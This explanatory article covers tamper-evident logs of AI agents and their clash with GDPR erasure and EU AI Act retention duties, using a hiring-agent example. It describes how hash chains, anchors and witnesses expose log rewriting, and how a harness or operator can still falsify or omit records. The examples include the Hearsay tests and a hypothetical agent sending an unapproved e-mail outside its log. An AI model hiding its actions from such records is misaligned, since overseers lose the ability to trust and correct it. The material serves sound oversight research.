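# Tamper-evident oversight records of AI agents and the duty to erase personal data

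## What an AI agent's log records and how tampering becomes detectable

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by calling tools such as databases, e-mail or web services. The software that runs the agent usually keeps a log with one record for each event (a prompt, a tool call, a decision, a human approval), and anyone who later needs to work out what the agent did relies mainly on it. Engineers can make the log tamper-evident, so that checks reveal whether a record was later changed or removed. But the records contain a lot of personal data, meaning information about identifiable living people, and those people may have a legal right to make the log's owner erase it. Tamper evidence conflicts with this right because the checks that detect a cover-up give the same result for a lawful erasure.

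### The log of one job application

Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applications. The agent processes an applicant's CV, a recruiter confirms the outcome, and the company rejects the applicant. In month four, the applicant asks the company to erase their data. The agent's run left eight log records.

| No. | Record | Contents | Whose personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session start | Time, model and software versions, the vacancy, the staff account that launched the run | Recruiter |
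| 2 | Applicant's CV | Full text, with the name and e-mail address of a referee | Applicant, referee |
| 3 | Agent's plan | The model's notes on what to do next, such as asking the referee about an 18-month gap in employment | Applicant, referee |
| 4 | Database lookup | A search for the applicant's name, and the result: an earlier application to the same company | Applicant |
| 5 | E-mail to the referee | The referee's address and questions about the applicant | Referee, applicant |
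| 6 | Referee's reply | An opinion of the applicant's work, and a signature with job title and telephone number | Referee, applicant |
| 7 | Rejection | The decision and the reasons for it | Applicant |
| 8 | Recruiter's approval | The recruiter's name, the time, and the decision that the recruiter approved | Recruiter, applicant |

Seven of the eight records concern the applicant, so erasing the CV alone would leave personal data in the log. Agents carry material forward from step to step, so the gap in employment appears again in the plan and the e-mail, and perhaps in the reasons for the rejection. Record 6 concerns both the referee and the applicant, since the referee's opinion is information about each of them. The referee never used the system and may not know that it exists. The recruiter, an employee, is named in the log to prove that a human being looked at the decision, and an investigator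 who doubts this will want that name.

Several parties have reason to read these records. The provider, which put the AI system on the market, looks for faults in records 1, 3 and 4. The deployer, here the company using the system, has to answer complaints and find out whether its recruiters review anything before they click. A regulator may want to examine thousands of runs together to see whether the agent treats some groups of applicants worse than others. A court and the applicant both want to know what happened in a single run. The applicant may well ask for the reasons in record 7 before asking for them to be erased.

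*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point for such logs in AI governance. It argues that society needs to know where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and proposes three means to that end: identifiers that mark an agent's outputs, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. The paper defines an activity log as a record of certain inputs and outputs of an agent, which either the deployer or a tool provider can hold. Its purpose is largely to let investigators trace a harm after an incident, through the agent's actions, to a particular user's choices. Logging of computer systems is far older, and frameworks for building agents already logged some actions when the paper appeared.

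Chan and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent that screens CVs, holds interviews, makes the final decision and then analyses how the new employees perform. Bias in such an agent could become entrenched before anyone notices it, and its worst effects might be visible only across many companies. They conclude that some logs may have to outlast the agent that produced them by a significant time. They also note that agent logs may count as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's general data protection law, and that once agents carry out tasks for people, information about the agents comes close to being information about the people. They propose collecting detail in proportion to risk and giving each reader the least access that serves a legitimate purpose. These measures limit who can see a referee's letter, but they don't help an applicant who wants the letter erased.

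Most agent logs in use today have no protection against editing. For *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) read the documentation of eleven tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that makes its stored records tamper-evident. The tools write to ordinary databases, where an administrator can alter or delete a row undetected. Among the big cloud services, Amazon's CloudTrail came closest with a feature that signs digests of log files, but it covers only the record that a program made a call, without the agent's prompts and answers. Seyedkazemi Ardebili is developing a system to fill this gap and so has an interest in finding it, but an independent audit of source code, described below, reached much the same result.

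### Hashes and the hash chain

A hash is a short value of fixed length that a program computes from data of any length. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the value is 32 bytes long whether the input is one word or ten thousand CVs. The hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba in hexadecimal, while the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3, so changing a single letter produces a hash that does not resemble the original. In practice, nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. Nor can anyone recover the data from its hash, unless the data is easy to guess. Anyone can hash every possible telephone number and look for a match, so careful designs add a long random value, called a salt, to the data before hashing it.

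Storing a hash beside each record would catch accidental damage but little else. Someone who edits a record can compute a new hash for it, and someone who deletes a record can delete its hash too. A hash chain removes the second possibility, and makes the first harder, by feeding each hash into the next:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function, and the two bars mean joining two pieces of data end to end before hashing them. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. The construction comes from Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's 1991 work on time-stamping digital documents, and designers of agent logs use it unchanged. For example, *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) places a program between the agent and its tools. The program compares each tool call with a signed authorisation, blocks the call if it does not fit, and adds the decision to a chain of this form.

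In the job application, h8 depends on record 8 and h7, h7 depends on record 7 and h6, and so on back to the session start. Suppose an administrator later edits record 4 to hide that the agent had found the earlier application. When an auditor recomputes the chain from the beginning, h1, h2 and h3 match the stored values, but h4 does not, because record 4 has changed. Each later value depends on the one before it, so h5 through h8 don't match either. The auditor can also tell that the mismatch begins at record 4.

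The administrator can try to remove the mismatch. Overwriting the stored h4 with the new value only moves the mismatch to record 5. Recomputing all five hashes from h4 to h8 removes it entirely, and a laptop can do that in far less than a second. The log then passes every check that an auditor can run on it, even though record 4 is false.

### Checkpoints and anchors

Keeping a copy of h8 where the administrator cannot reach it makes the rewriting detectable. A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's latest hash at a given time, and an anchor is a copy of a checkpoint held by someone the log's operator does not control, such as an auditor or a public time-stamping service. If h8 is anchored, the rewritten chain ends in a hash that does not match the anchored one. A signature alone would not be enough, because the operator holds the signing key and can sign a new checkpoint for the rewritten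 log. Anchoring also suits private data, because the eight records stay inside the company and only a 32-byte hash, a date and a signature leave it.

The company can still revise anything it writes after its last anchored checkpoint. If it anchors a checkpoint every midnight and the recruiter approves the rejection at ten in the morning, the company has fourteen hours to rewrite or drop record 8. Racioppi concedes this gap in Mandato, a system still under construction, and names two remedies: shorter intervals between checkpoints, or a second party that co-signs.

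An older design narrows the gap by destroying the secret that protects each record after it is used. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, consider a machine that works honestly until an attacker captures it, such as an electronic wallet or a server under attack over the network. The machine starts with a secret that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each record, it uses the secret to compute an authentication code over the current value of the hash chain, then replaces the secret with its hash and destroys the old one. An attacker who takes over after record 6 finds the secret for record 7 but cannot recover the secrets for records 1 to 6, because nobody can reverse the hash. The attacker can delete those records but cannot write substitutes that the trusted computer would accept.

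Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged two limits. Nothing protects records written after the machine is captured, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. Nor can any cryptographic method prevent deletion. Cryptography can only guarantee that somebody will notice the loss, while preventing it requires something physical, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. A third limit follows from the situation they assumed. Their scheme is designed to protect a machine's owner against an intruder, but in the job application the party with a motive to change the log may be the owner. A company that secretly keeps a copy of the first secret can compute all the later ones and forge any record, unless someone outside the company already holds a checkpoint.

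In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that the party keeping the log is its only author and that nobody ever trusts it. The keeper signs a new checkpoint after every event, and whoever submitted the event passes the checkpoint on to auditors. The auditors ask for proof that a particular event is in the log and that the log behind a later checkpoint still contains everything in the log behind an earlier one. Crosby and Wallach insist that this auditing is indispensable. If the keeper knows that nobody will ever audit a given checkpoint, it can change the events beneath it at no risk, and the log is then not tamper-evident in any useful sense.

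Auditing a hash chain takes a lot of data, however. To confirm that record 7 belongs under the anchored h8, a court needs h6, record 7 and record 8, because record 8 went into h8. In a log that holds many applications one after another, proving one applicant's record would require the records of everyone who came later, or just their hashes if the log chains hashes of records instead of the records themselves. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach calculated that the proof for a randomly chosen event would contain 40 million hashes on average, about 800 megabytes.

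### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree reduces that figure to a few kilobytes. The program hashes each record separately, and these hashes form the leaves of the tree. It then joins neighbouring leaves in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, is left. With eight records there are eight leaves, then four hashes above them, then two, then the root. Like h8 in the chain, the root changes if anything beneath it changes, and it goes into a checkpoint.

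Suppose the applicant's lawyer wants to show that a certain CV is the one the agent received as record 2. The lawyer hashes the CV to get leaf 2 and needs three more hashes from the company: leaf 1, the hash above records 3 and 4, and the hash above records 5 to 8. Combining leaf 1 with leaf 2 gives the hash above records 1 and 2. Combining that with the hash above records 3 and 4 gives the hash above records 1 to 4, and combining that with the hash above records 5 to 8 gives the root, which the lawyer compares with the anchored checkpoint. The lawyer never sees the contents of the other seven records.

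Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of about a million records (2 to the power of 20) therefore needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach measured about 3,100 bytes for their log of 80 million events, partly because every node in their prototype also carried labels for searching. Their program added 1,750 events a second on one processor core of the time, and more than four fifths of the work was on signatures. An agent that screens job applications will not come near that rate, so the processing load is not a good reason to leave its log unprotected.

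The tree also lets auditors check, with little extra data, that the company has only added records. An auditor who kept the root after record 4 and now receives the root after record 8 needs one more value, the hash above records 5 to 8. Hashing the old root together with this value must give the new root. If it does, the first four records are unchanged and the company has only added to them. Such a consistency proof needs at most one hash more than the number of levels in the tree. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the exact rules. It also puts one marker byte in front of a record and a different one in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a point inside the tree as a record.

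That specification belongs to Certificate Transparency, the largest system that works in this way. Websites use certificates to identify themselves to browsers, and an authority that issues a certificate to the wrong party lets an impostor pose as a bank. Authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs before browsers will accept them. *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* (agwa.name) explains that each log returns a signed receipt, the authority includes the receipts in the certificate, and browsers refuse to load the site if there are too few. Billions of certificates a year pass through these logs, and domain owners can search them for certificates that nobody ordered. The technology is still changing. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of free certificates, had decided to close its logs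 of the original design in favour of a newer one.

Experience with certificate logs has shown that a dishonest operator can keep two versions of a log and show each to a different audience. A company could do the same with an agent's log. It might give the regulator a version in which a recruiter approved the rejection, and give the applicant's lawyer one without that record, each with valid proofs and its own signed root. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem outside their specification and accept that users must trust the log for now. The current remedy is a witness, a party that signs a checkpoint only after verifying that the checkpoint extends the ones it signed before, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains. If the regulator and the lawyer both insist on signatures from the same honest witness, the company cannot satisfy them with two different logs.

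Certificate logs can discard old records, but their method is of little use to the applicant. Each log accepts only certificates that expire within a set period, typically six months long. Once that period ends, all the log's entries are worthless and its operator can shut it down. This works because each certificate's expiry date is fixed from the outset. An erasure request, however, comes at an unpredictable time and concerns one person, while the neighbouring records about other applicants have to stay.

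### Why deleting a record breaks verification

In month four the company accepts the applicant's request, and an administrator deletes record 2 and its hash from the log. The next auditor computes h1 without trouble. Record 3 now follows h1, so the auditor hashes h1 together with record 3 and compares the result with the stored h3. They differ because the stored h3 was computed from h2, so verification fails at record 3.

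Overwriting the CV with the word "erased" is also detectable, because the hash of the new text is not h2. Renumbering the remaining seven records and recomputing the chain from the gap onwards makes the log consistent with itself, but its final hash no longer matches the one the company anchored on the day of the rejection. To the auditor, this looks worse than a gap, because it suggests that someone rewrote the history of the run and tried to conceal it. The company could ask the holder of the anchor to replace the old checkpoint with a new one, but a holder who agreed to that could no longer serve as a safeguard.

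In each of these cases, the auditor learns that the log has changed but not why. If the company had deleted record 2 because it feared a lawsuit over a qualification that the CV listed and the agent overlooked, the check would have failed in the same way. The check fails whatever the reason for the change, which makes tampering detectable but also makes it difficult to erase personal data.

Deleting the CV but keeping h2 does less damage. The auditor can no longer confirm that h2 is correct, but can take it as given, compute h3 from h2 and record 3, compare the result with the stored h3, and continue in this way to the anchored h8. A Merkle tree also tolerates this deletion. If leaf 2 remains, the root does not change and the proofs for the other seven records still work. If leaf 2 is also deleted but the hash above records 1 and 2 remains, only record 1 among them loses its proof, which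 needed leaf 2. Most attempts to reconcile tamper evidence with erasure build on this kind of deletion. Others use a hash function that lets an authorised party replace a record without changing its hash.

Leaving the hash behind creates two problems. A hash of somebody's CV may itself legally count as personal data, and the auditor still cannot tell whether the company was entitled to remove the missing content. Crosby and Wallach partly solved the second problem with a method they called safe deletion. Each event is labelled when it enters the log, the tree combines the labels on the way up to the root, and the parties agree in advance on a rule for which events the log must keep. The log's keeper can then replace the other events with stubs and prove that the rule did not require keeping any of them. In one test, they deleted about 98 per cent of a log of four million events, keeping only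 those from a single computer, and could still prove that the deletion was proper.

This solution works well for old system messages but poorly for erasure requests. The kinds of label are fixed when the log begins, so the company would have to label each of the eight records with every person who appears in it, including a referee named in the middle of a CV. The stub also keeps the labels along with the hash, so after the erasure the log would still show that the records at positions 2 to 8 had been about this applicant.

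### Events that never entered the log

Hashes can show whether the records have changed since the software wrote them (integrity), but not whether the software recorded everything that happened (completeness). Suppose that between records 4 and 5 the agent also searched the web for the applicant's name and read a post about an illness, but its software wrote no record of the search. The eight records would still form an unbroken chain and match the anchor, but no one reading the log could tell that the post may have influenced the rejection.

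Kelsey himself wrote that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written", in a mailing-list message preserved by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turns this into an argument about what an auditor may conclude. In an example invented for teaching, a firm claims that a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends. The agent's log is signed and chained, it verifies, and it shows three e-mails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, run by another team, shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route outside its log, the log may have lost an entry, or an employee may have used the same account. The auditor cannot tell which and has to leave the question of that e-mail open.

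The proof compares two versions of the same month. In the first, the agent sent three e-mails, all with approval. In the second, it also sent a fourth without approval and left it out of its log. An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same three entries in both cases, so any rule that confirms the firm's claim in the first case will wrongly confirm it in the second. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints held by outsiders cannot reveal the omission, because they cover only events that were written down. A record helps if it is kept by an independent writer, such as the gateway, that every relevant action has to pass through.

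Refuting a company's claim about oversight takes less evidence than confirming it. If the company says that a recruiter approves every rejection, an auditor can refute the claim with one authenticated rejection that has no matching entry in a complete record of approvals. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs independent evidence of every rejection the agent issued. Zhao proves this difference for a simplified model in which the audited party may leave out actions but never invents them, and the independent writer is accurate. Real software can both omit actions and invent them.

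*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Zhao cites, tested whether a hash chain and a separate ledger could expose false records written by the harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and writes the log. The experiment added a hash chain to the harness of an existing programming assistant, then made the harness write false records during its runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28. A separate program, which the harness did not control, recorded what was sent to the model and what came back. Checking each record against the other exposed all 28 falsehoods.

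The first half of that result was almost certain in advance, because a harness that hashes whatever it writes will hash false entries as well as true ones. The second half is stronger evidence, although the researchers already knew what was false. They then ran a harder test on records that no one had seen when they fixed the rules of comparison. The ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. All of these tests used programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, which differ considerably from a recruitment process that runs for weeks.

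Omissions also occur outside experiments. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used programming harness, rejects replies in which the model requests several tools at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in it indicated a gap. The team also used language models to examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three had an append-only log that the framework itself writes. This independent audit supports Seyedkazemi Ardebili's survey.

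Relying on a second record means trusting whoever keeps it. If the company runs both the agent and the ledger, it can in principle rewrite both records. For this reason, Dai and colleagues also fetched the model vendor's own stored copies of 708 calls, which the ledger's operator could not have altered. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. In the job application, the company's mail gateway could similarly confirm records 5 and 6, and the vendor's copies could confirm what the model wrote in records 3 and 7.

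These safeguards work by making more copies of the personal data. The ledger in the experiment held largely the same content as the records it checked, so it needed 1.08 times as much space, or 2.78 times as much in the form in which the researchers stored it. For the company, that would mean a second copy of the CV and the referee's letter, and a third at the model vendor. Zhao advises that the second writer keep only the fields the check requires, and limit who can access them and how long they are stored. For record 5, the time, the referee's address and a hash of the message might be enough. Even so, an erasure request in month four has to reach every place that holds a copy, including some that are useful as evidence because the company does not control them.

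## What the law says must be kept and what must be erased

Two European laws determine which of those copies the company may hold. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires providers and deployers of certain systems to keep logs for a minimum period. The GDPR requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to delete the data once it has no good reason to hold them. In the job application, the company is both deployer and controller, so both duties can apply to the same eight records.

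### The duty to keep logs

The logging rules cover AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including recruitment tasks such as filtering applications or evaluating candidates. A system that performs only a narrow preparatory task can fall outside this class, but not if it profiles people, as an agent that assesses CVs does.

Under the design requirements in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The logs must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, and capture events that help people spot risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a list of minimum contents. Those logs must show when each use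 began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. Recruitment has no such list, so Article 12 does not specifically require the full text of the CV in record 2 or the recruiter's name in record 8.

Two further articles require the provider and the deployer each to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The provider's duty is in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, a law firm's copy of the provision, and the deployer's is in paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26*. If the provider runs the agent as an online service, it may hold all eight records and the company none. Under both articles, the minimum applies unless EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data".

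Six months is short compared with the ten years for which Article 18 makes providers keep a system's technical documentation, though that documentation need not contain anything about an applicant. Under the version of Article 77 that the EU adopted in July 2026, a body that enforces equality law can go through the market surveillance authority, which regulates AI systems, to obtain material that the Act requires. The authority may request that material from the provider or deployer. If the equality body asks in month nine, the company may already have lawfully deleted the log.

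### Whether the Act requires tamper evidence

Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act do not contain the term "tamper-evident" or anything equivalent. A company can satisfy the wording of all three by keeping its logs in an ordinary database for six months. Vendors of logging software nevertheless often present tamper evidence as a legal requirement. For example, *EU AI Act Article 12* (Pico, 2026) states that Article 12 mandates tamper-evident logging for high-risk agents.

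Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* is more accurate. It notes that Article 12 doesn't use the word "tamper-proof", but makes the practical point that a regulator may ask six months later for proof that nobody has modified the log. This is a good reason to use hash chains and anchors, which make the log more valuable as evidence, but it doesn't show that a log without them breaches Article 12.

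Two other provisions come closer to requiring tamper-evident logs. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR requires appropriate security for personal data, including protection against unlawful processing and accidental loss. A regulator could cite either against a company whose logs anyone could overwrite, but neither is aimed at a company that alters its own logs.

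Since the Act doesn't require an unbroken hash chain, the company cannot refuse the applicant's erasure request merely because deleting a record would make verification fail. The company chose that design, and the GDPR contains no exception for systems that make deletion difficult.

### When the duties begin

None of these duties to log and store applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, including those for recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The regulation does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

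Many older systems will stay outside the rules even then. Under Article 111(2) as amended, a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the regulation's preamble, selling one unit before that date is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. A provider that first sold its screening agent in 2026 and never altered the design could therefore still sell it in 2029 without these duties. But agents rarely stay the same for that long, and the provider would have to consider whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

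If the company rejects the applicant today, it cannot rely on the AI Act to refuse erasure in four months, because the Act's duty to keep records does not yet bind it. It may have other reasons to refuse.

### What the draft standards add

The Act's logging provisions are brief, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard has this effect only after the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Two draft standards deal with logs.

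The European draft prEN 18229-1 (iTeh Standards, *AI trustworthiness framework*, May 2026 version) defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A provider might meet this definition by keeping software versions, settings and error rates, without keeping any applicant's CV. The account does not have to be sufficient for an applicant who wants to know why a particular application failed.

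The draft has a stricter rule for irreversible harm. The provider must consider whether any hazardous situation it has identified could cause such harm and, if so, keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, so discrimination could qualify, although it is debatable whether losing one job opportunity is irreversible. The kind of bias Chan and colleagues described, which is visible only across many companies, might take years to detect. A provider that took this rule seriously could end up keeping logs several times longer than six months.

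The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, makes tamper evidence optional. The November 2025 text, in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, says that logging "can include" validation and integrity checks to ensure that nobody has tampered with the log data. In standards, "can" expresses a possibility, not a requirement. The draft does require the organisation to identify its requirements for protecting integrity and confidentiality. It also requires the organisation's technical documentation to explain any limits set for privacy and to include a data retention policy. A provider could therefore document a sensible deletion schedule and conform to the draft without computing any hashes.

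Neither text was final at the last published update. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the catalogue of the German standards body DIN, already lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but the European version still has a final-draft prefix. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the organisations that issue European standards, have agreed to skip the usual formal vote on AI standards if the enquiry goes well, and to leave the comments for the next version. Even so, prEN 18229-1 is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties for recruitment begin, and the Commission's review will take additional time.

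### The duty to erase

The GDPR limits what the company may hold even if nobody complains. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires (data minimisation). Article 5(1)(e) allows the company to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). Before the agent processed its first CV, the company should therefore have decided how long to keep each of the eight records.

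Article 17(1) gives the applicant a right to have their data erased without undue delay, but only on certain grounds. The most obvious ground here is that the company no longer needs the data for their original purpose, since the recruitment ended with the rejection. The right may also apply if the applicant has successfully objected to the processing or if the processing was unlawful from the start. The company normally has one month to respond. If it erases the data, it must also notify anyone it disclosed them to, such as the model vendor, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The referee has the same right over their own data in records 2, 3, 5 and 6, and can use it whether or not the applicant does.

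Two of the exceptions in Article 17(3) matter for logs. Point (b) covers processing necessary to comply with a legal obligation under EU or member state law, and point (e) covers processing necessary to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. Both apply only to the extent that the processing is necessary. If the company needs the reasons in record 7 to defend itself, that doesn't entitle it to keep the referee's telephone number in record 6.

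Under Article 21, an applicant has no right to object when a company processes data to comply with the law. If the company relies on its own legitimate interests, as most companies do for security and debugging logs, the applicant can object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the applicant's interests, or that it needs the data for legal claims.

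Article 18 provides an alternative to erasure called restriction. The company keeps the data but may only store them, unless the applicant consents or further use is needed for a legal claim, to protect another person's rights, or for an important public interest. Applicants can demand restriction while the company considers an objection, or when the company no longer needs the data but the applicant needs them for a legal claim. Someone who suspects discrimination would do better to request restriction than erasure, because erasure could destroy their best evidence.

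The AI Act also requires some data to be deleted. Article 4a, new since July 2026, exceptionally allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They must delete these data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A company that tests its agent in this way cannot keep the test data in a permanent log, even as oversight records.

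### Two laws that defer to each other

The exceptions in the two laws are circular, because the right to erasure does not apply when there is a legal duty to keep the data, and the duty to keep the logs does not apply where it conflicts with data protection law.

On one reading, the applicant's request takes priority. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, which the EU reworded in July 2026, provides that the Act does not affect the GDPR, except for Article 4a and certain supervised trials of new systems. If the GDPR applies in full, on this view, a valid erasure request falls under the reservation in Article 26(6), and the company must delete before the six months are over.

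The opposite reading is stronger. The GDPR sets no different period for logs, and the right to erasure in Article 17 does not apply where a legal obligation makes processing necessary, so it is hard to see how the GDPR "provides otherwise". If any erasure request could end the six months early, the minimum would protect only records that nobody wanted erased, and a deployer could lose much of its log within weeks. On this reading, the reservation covers cases in which data protection law sets a specific limit or forbade the company to record the information in the first place. No court can have settled the question, because the AI Act's logging duties do not yet apply.

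Article 26(6) covers the logs that the system automatically generates but does not say how detailed they must be. Under the second reading, a provider that programs its agent to log every CV in full could therefore increase the data that its customers must keep and that applicants cannot have erased. Data minimisation is the main check on this. The company would have to show that the full CV served one of the purposes in Article 12, and for many of those purposes, a reference to a separately stored CV would be enough.

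Official guidance could resolve much of this. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, have been preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR apply together, but do not appear to have adopted them by early December 2026. The Commission must also issue guidelines on the AI Act alone. Since July, the list of subjects for these has included the deployer's duties in Article 26, alongside Article 12, but it still omits the provider's duty in Article 19.

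### Logs that no law requires

Many agent logs fall outside the AI Act's duty to keep logs. An agent that books business travel or sorts customers' e-mails is usually not high-risk, so its operator has no duty under Article 26(6) to keep its logs. The duty also does not cover extra detail that a company records to debug its software, or records that it keeps for longer than the law requires. The exception for legal obligations does not apply to any of these logs, so the company needs another justification for keeping them, typically its legitimate interest in security or accountability. The company must be able to show that this interest outweighs the interests of the people in the log.

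The Court of Justice of the EU decided a similar issue in December 2023, in two cases about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. When a court releases an insolvent person from their remaining debts, a public register shows this for six months. SCHUFA copied the entries and kept them for three years, in line with its industry's code of conduct. The Court held that the agency could not keep the entries longer than the public register did, and that the people concerned could have them erased. It also held that a code of conduct could not justify storage that failed the GDPR's balancing test.

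The parallel is limited because six months was the maximum for the public register but is the minimum for AI logs, so the judgment does not forbid a company to keep a log for a year. It does suggest how a court might treat a company that relies on a technical standard. If a provider sets a three-year retention period on the basis of prEN 18229-1, the standard can help show what is "appropriate to the intended purpose" under the AI Act. But the standard is not a law, and it cannot create the legal obligation that Article 17(3)(b) requires.

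### The applicant's request on a timeline

Suppose the company is French, its agent came on the market after the new rules took effect, and it rejects the applicant on 1 February 2028. France gives people unusually long to sue over discrimination. Under Article L1134-5 of its Labour Code, they have five years from when the discrimination comes to light to claim damages.

| Date | Event | What must go | What may stay |
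|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2028 | The agent's run and the rejection | Anything the company had no need to record | The eight log records |
| 1 June 2028 | The erasure request; a reply is normally due by 1 July | Copies outside the required log that serve no current purpose, such as the CV in a pool of future candidates or a debugging file | Log records that Article 26(6) covers |
| 1 August 2028 | The six-month minimum ends | Records that the company held only to comply with the AI Act | Records that it can show it needs for a possible discrimination claim |
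| 1 February 2033 | Five years since the rejection | Everything that remains, unless a claim is pending or the company can show that one is still likely | Nothing by default |

The company should thus respond to the request in month four by deleting the spare copies and explaining that it is keeping the log, on what ground and until when. This is probably not what the applicant expects. The company cannot ignore the request until August and then delete everything. It could take up to two further months to respond only if the complexity or number of requests made this necessary.

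The question is harder in August, because the applicant has not sued and may never do so. Lawyers can argue for a strict reading of the exception for legal claims. In its 2018 guidelines on sending personal data abroad, the European Data Protection Board interpreted a rule with the same wording and concluded that the mere possibility of future proceedings was not enough. On that approach, the company would need some sign of a dispute, such as a letter from the applicant's lawyer.

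The argument for keeping some records is that the employer may need them to defend itself against a discrimination claim. Under French law, an applicant only has to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer then has to prove that it had objective reasons unrelated to discrimination. A company that had erased records 7 and 8 would have to do this from memory. French practice has a compromise called intermediate archiving, in which the company moves the data out of everyday use and lets only a few people, such as its lawyers, consult them. The employer's burden of proof supports keeping the reasons and the approval, and perhaps the CV they relied on. It hardly supports keeping the agent's notes about contacting the referee, unless the gap in employment played a part in the decision.

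A defence may also require other people's data. To show that it treated the applicant fairly, the company has to compare the application with that of the person it hired, and perhaps with dozens of others. Those applicants can ask for erasure too. If the company keeps only the records of people who seem likely to sue, it may not have the records it needs for comparison. The five years begin when the discrimination comes to light, which may be long after the rejection. No fixed date rules out every claim, so the company has to choose a defensible cut-off and accept some risk.

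If the applicant sues, there is an actual dispute, so the exception clearly applies to the relevant records. The company then has to stop deleting those records on schedule, which is called a legal hold.

### California and the United Kingdom

In California, the company would have less trouble justifying its log. State rules on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep applications and the data used in or resulting from such systems for at least four years, and the California Consumer Privacy Act lets a business refuse deletion where the law requires it to keep the data. The right to delete is also narrower, since it covers only information that the business collected from the person asking. The applicant's CV falls within it, but the referee's reply probably doesn't, because it came from somebody else. The UK kept the wording of Article 17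 when it left the EU, but has no equivalent of Article 26(6), so a company there would have to rely mainly on the exception for legal claims. British law is clearer about prospective proceedings, because the Data Protection Act 2018 expressly includes them when it lifts the right to erasure to the extent that it would prevent a company from disclosing data necessary for legal proceedings.

### A court order that overrode deletion

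A court can also require a company to keep data that it would otherwise delete. The best-known example concerns the logs of ChatGPT. The New York Times sued ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had infringed its copyright by training models on its articles. A federal court in Manhattan now handles the case together with similar suits by other publishers and authors. The news organisations wanted to see whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles for its users. OpenAI normally deleted a conversation within 30 days of a user's request, and they argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be particularly likely to delete those conversations.

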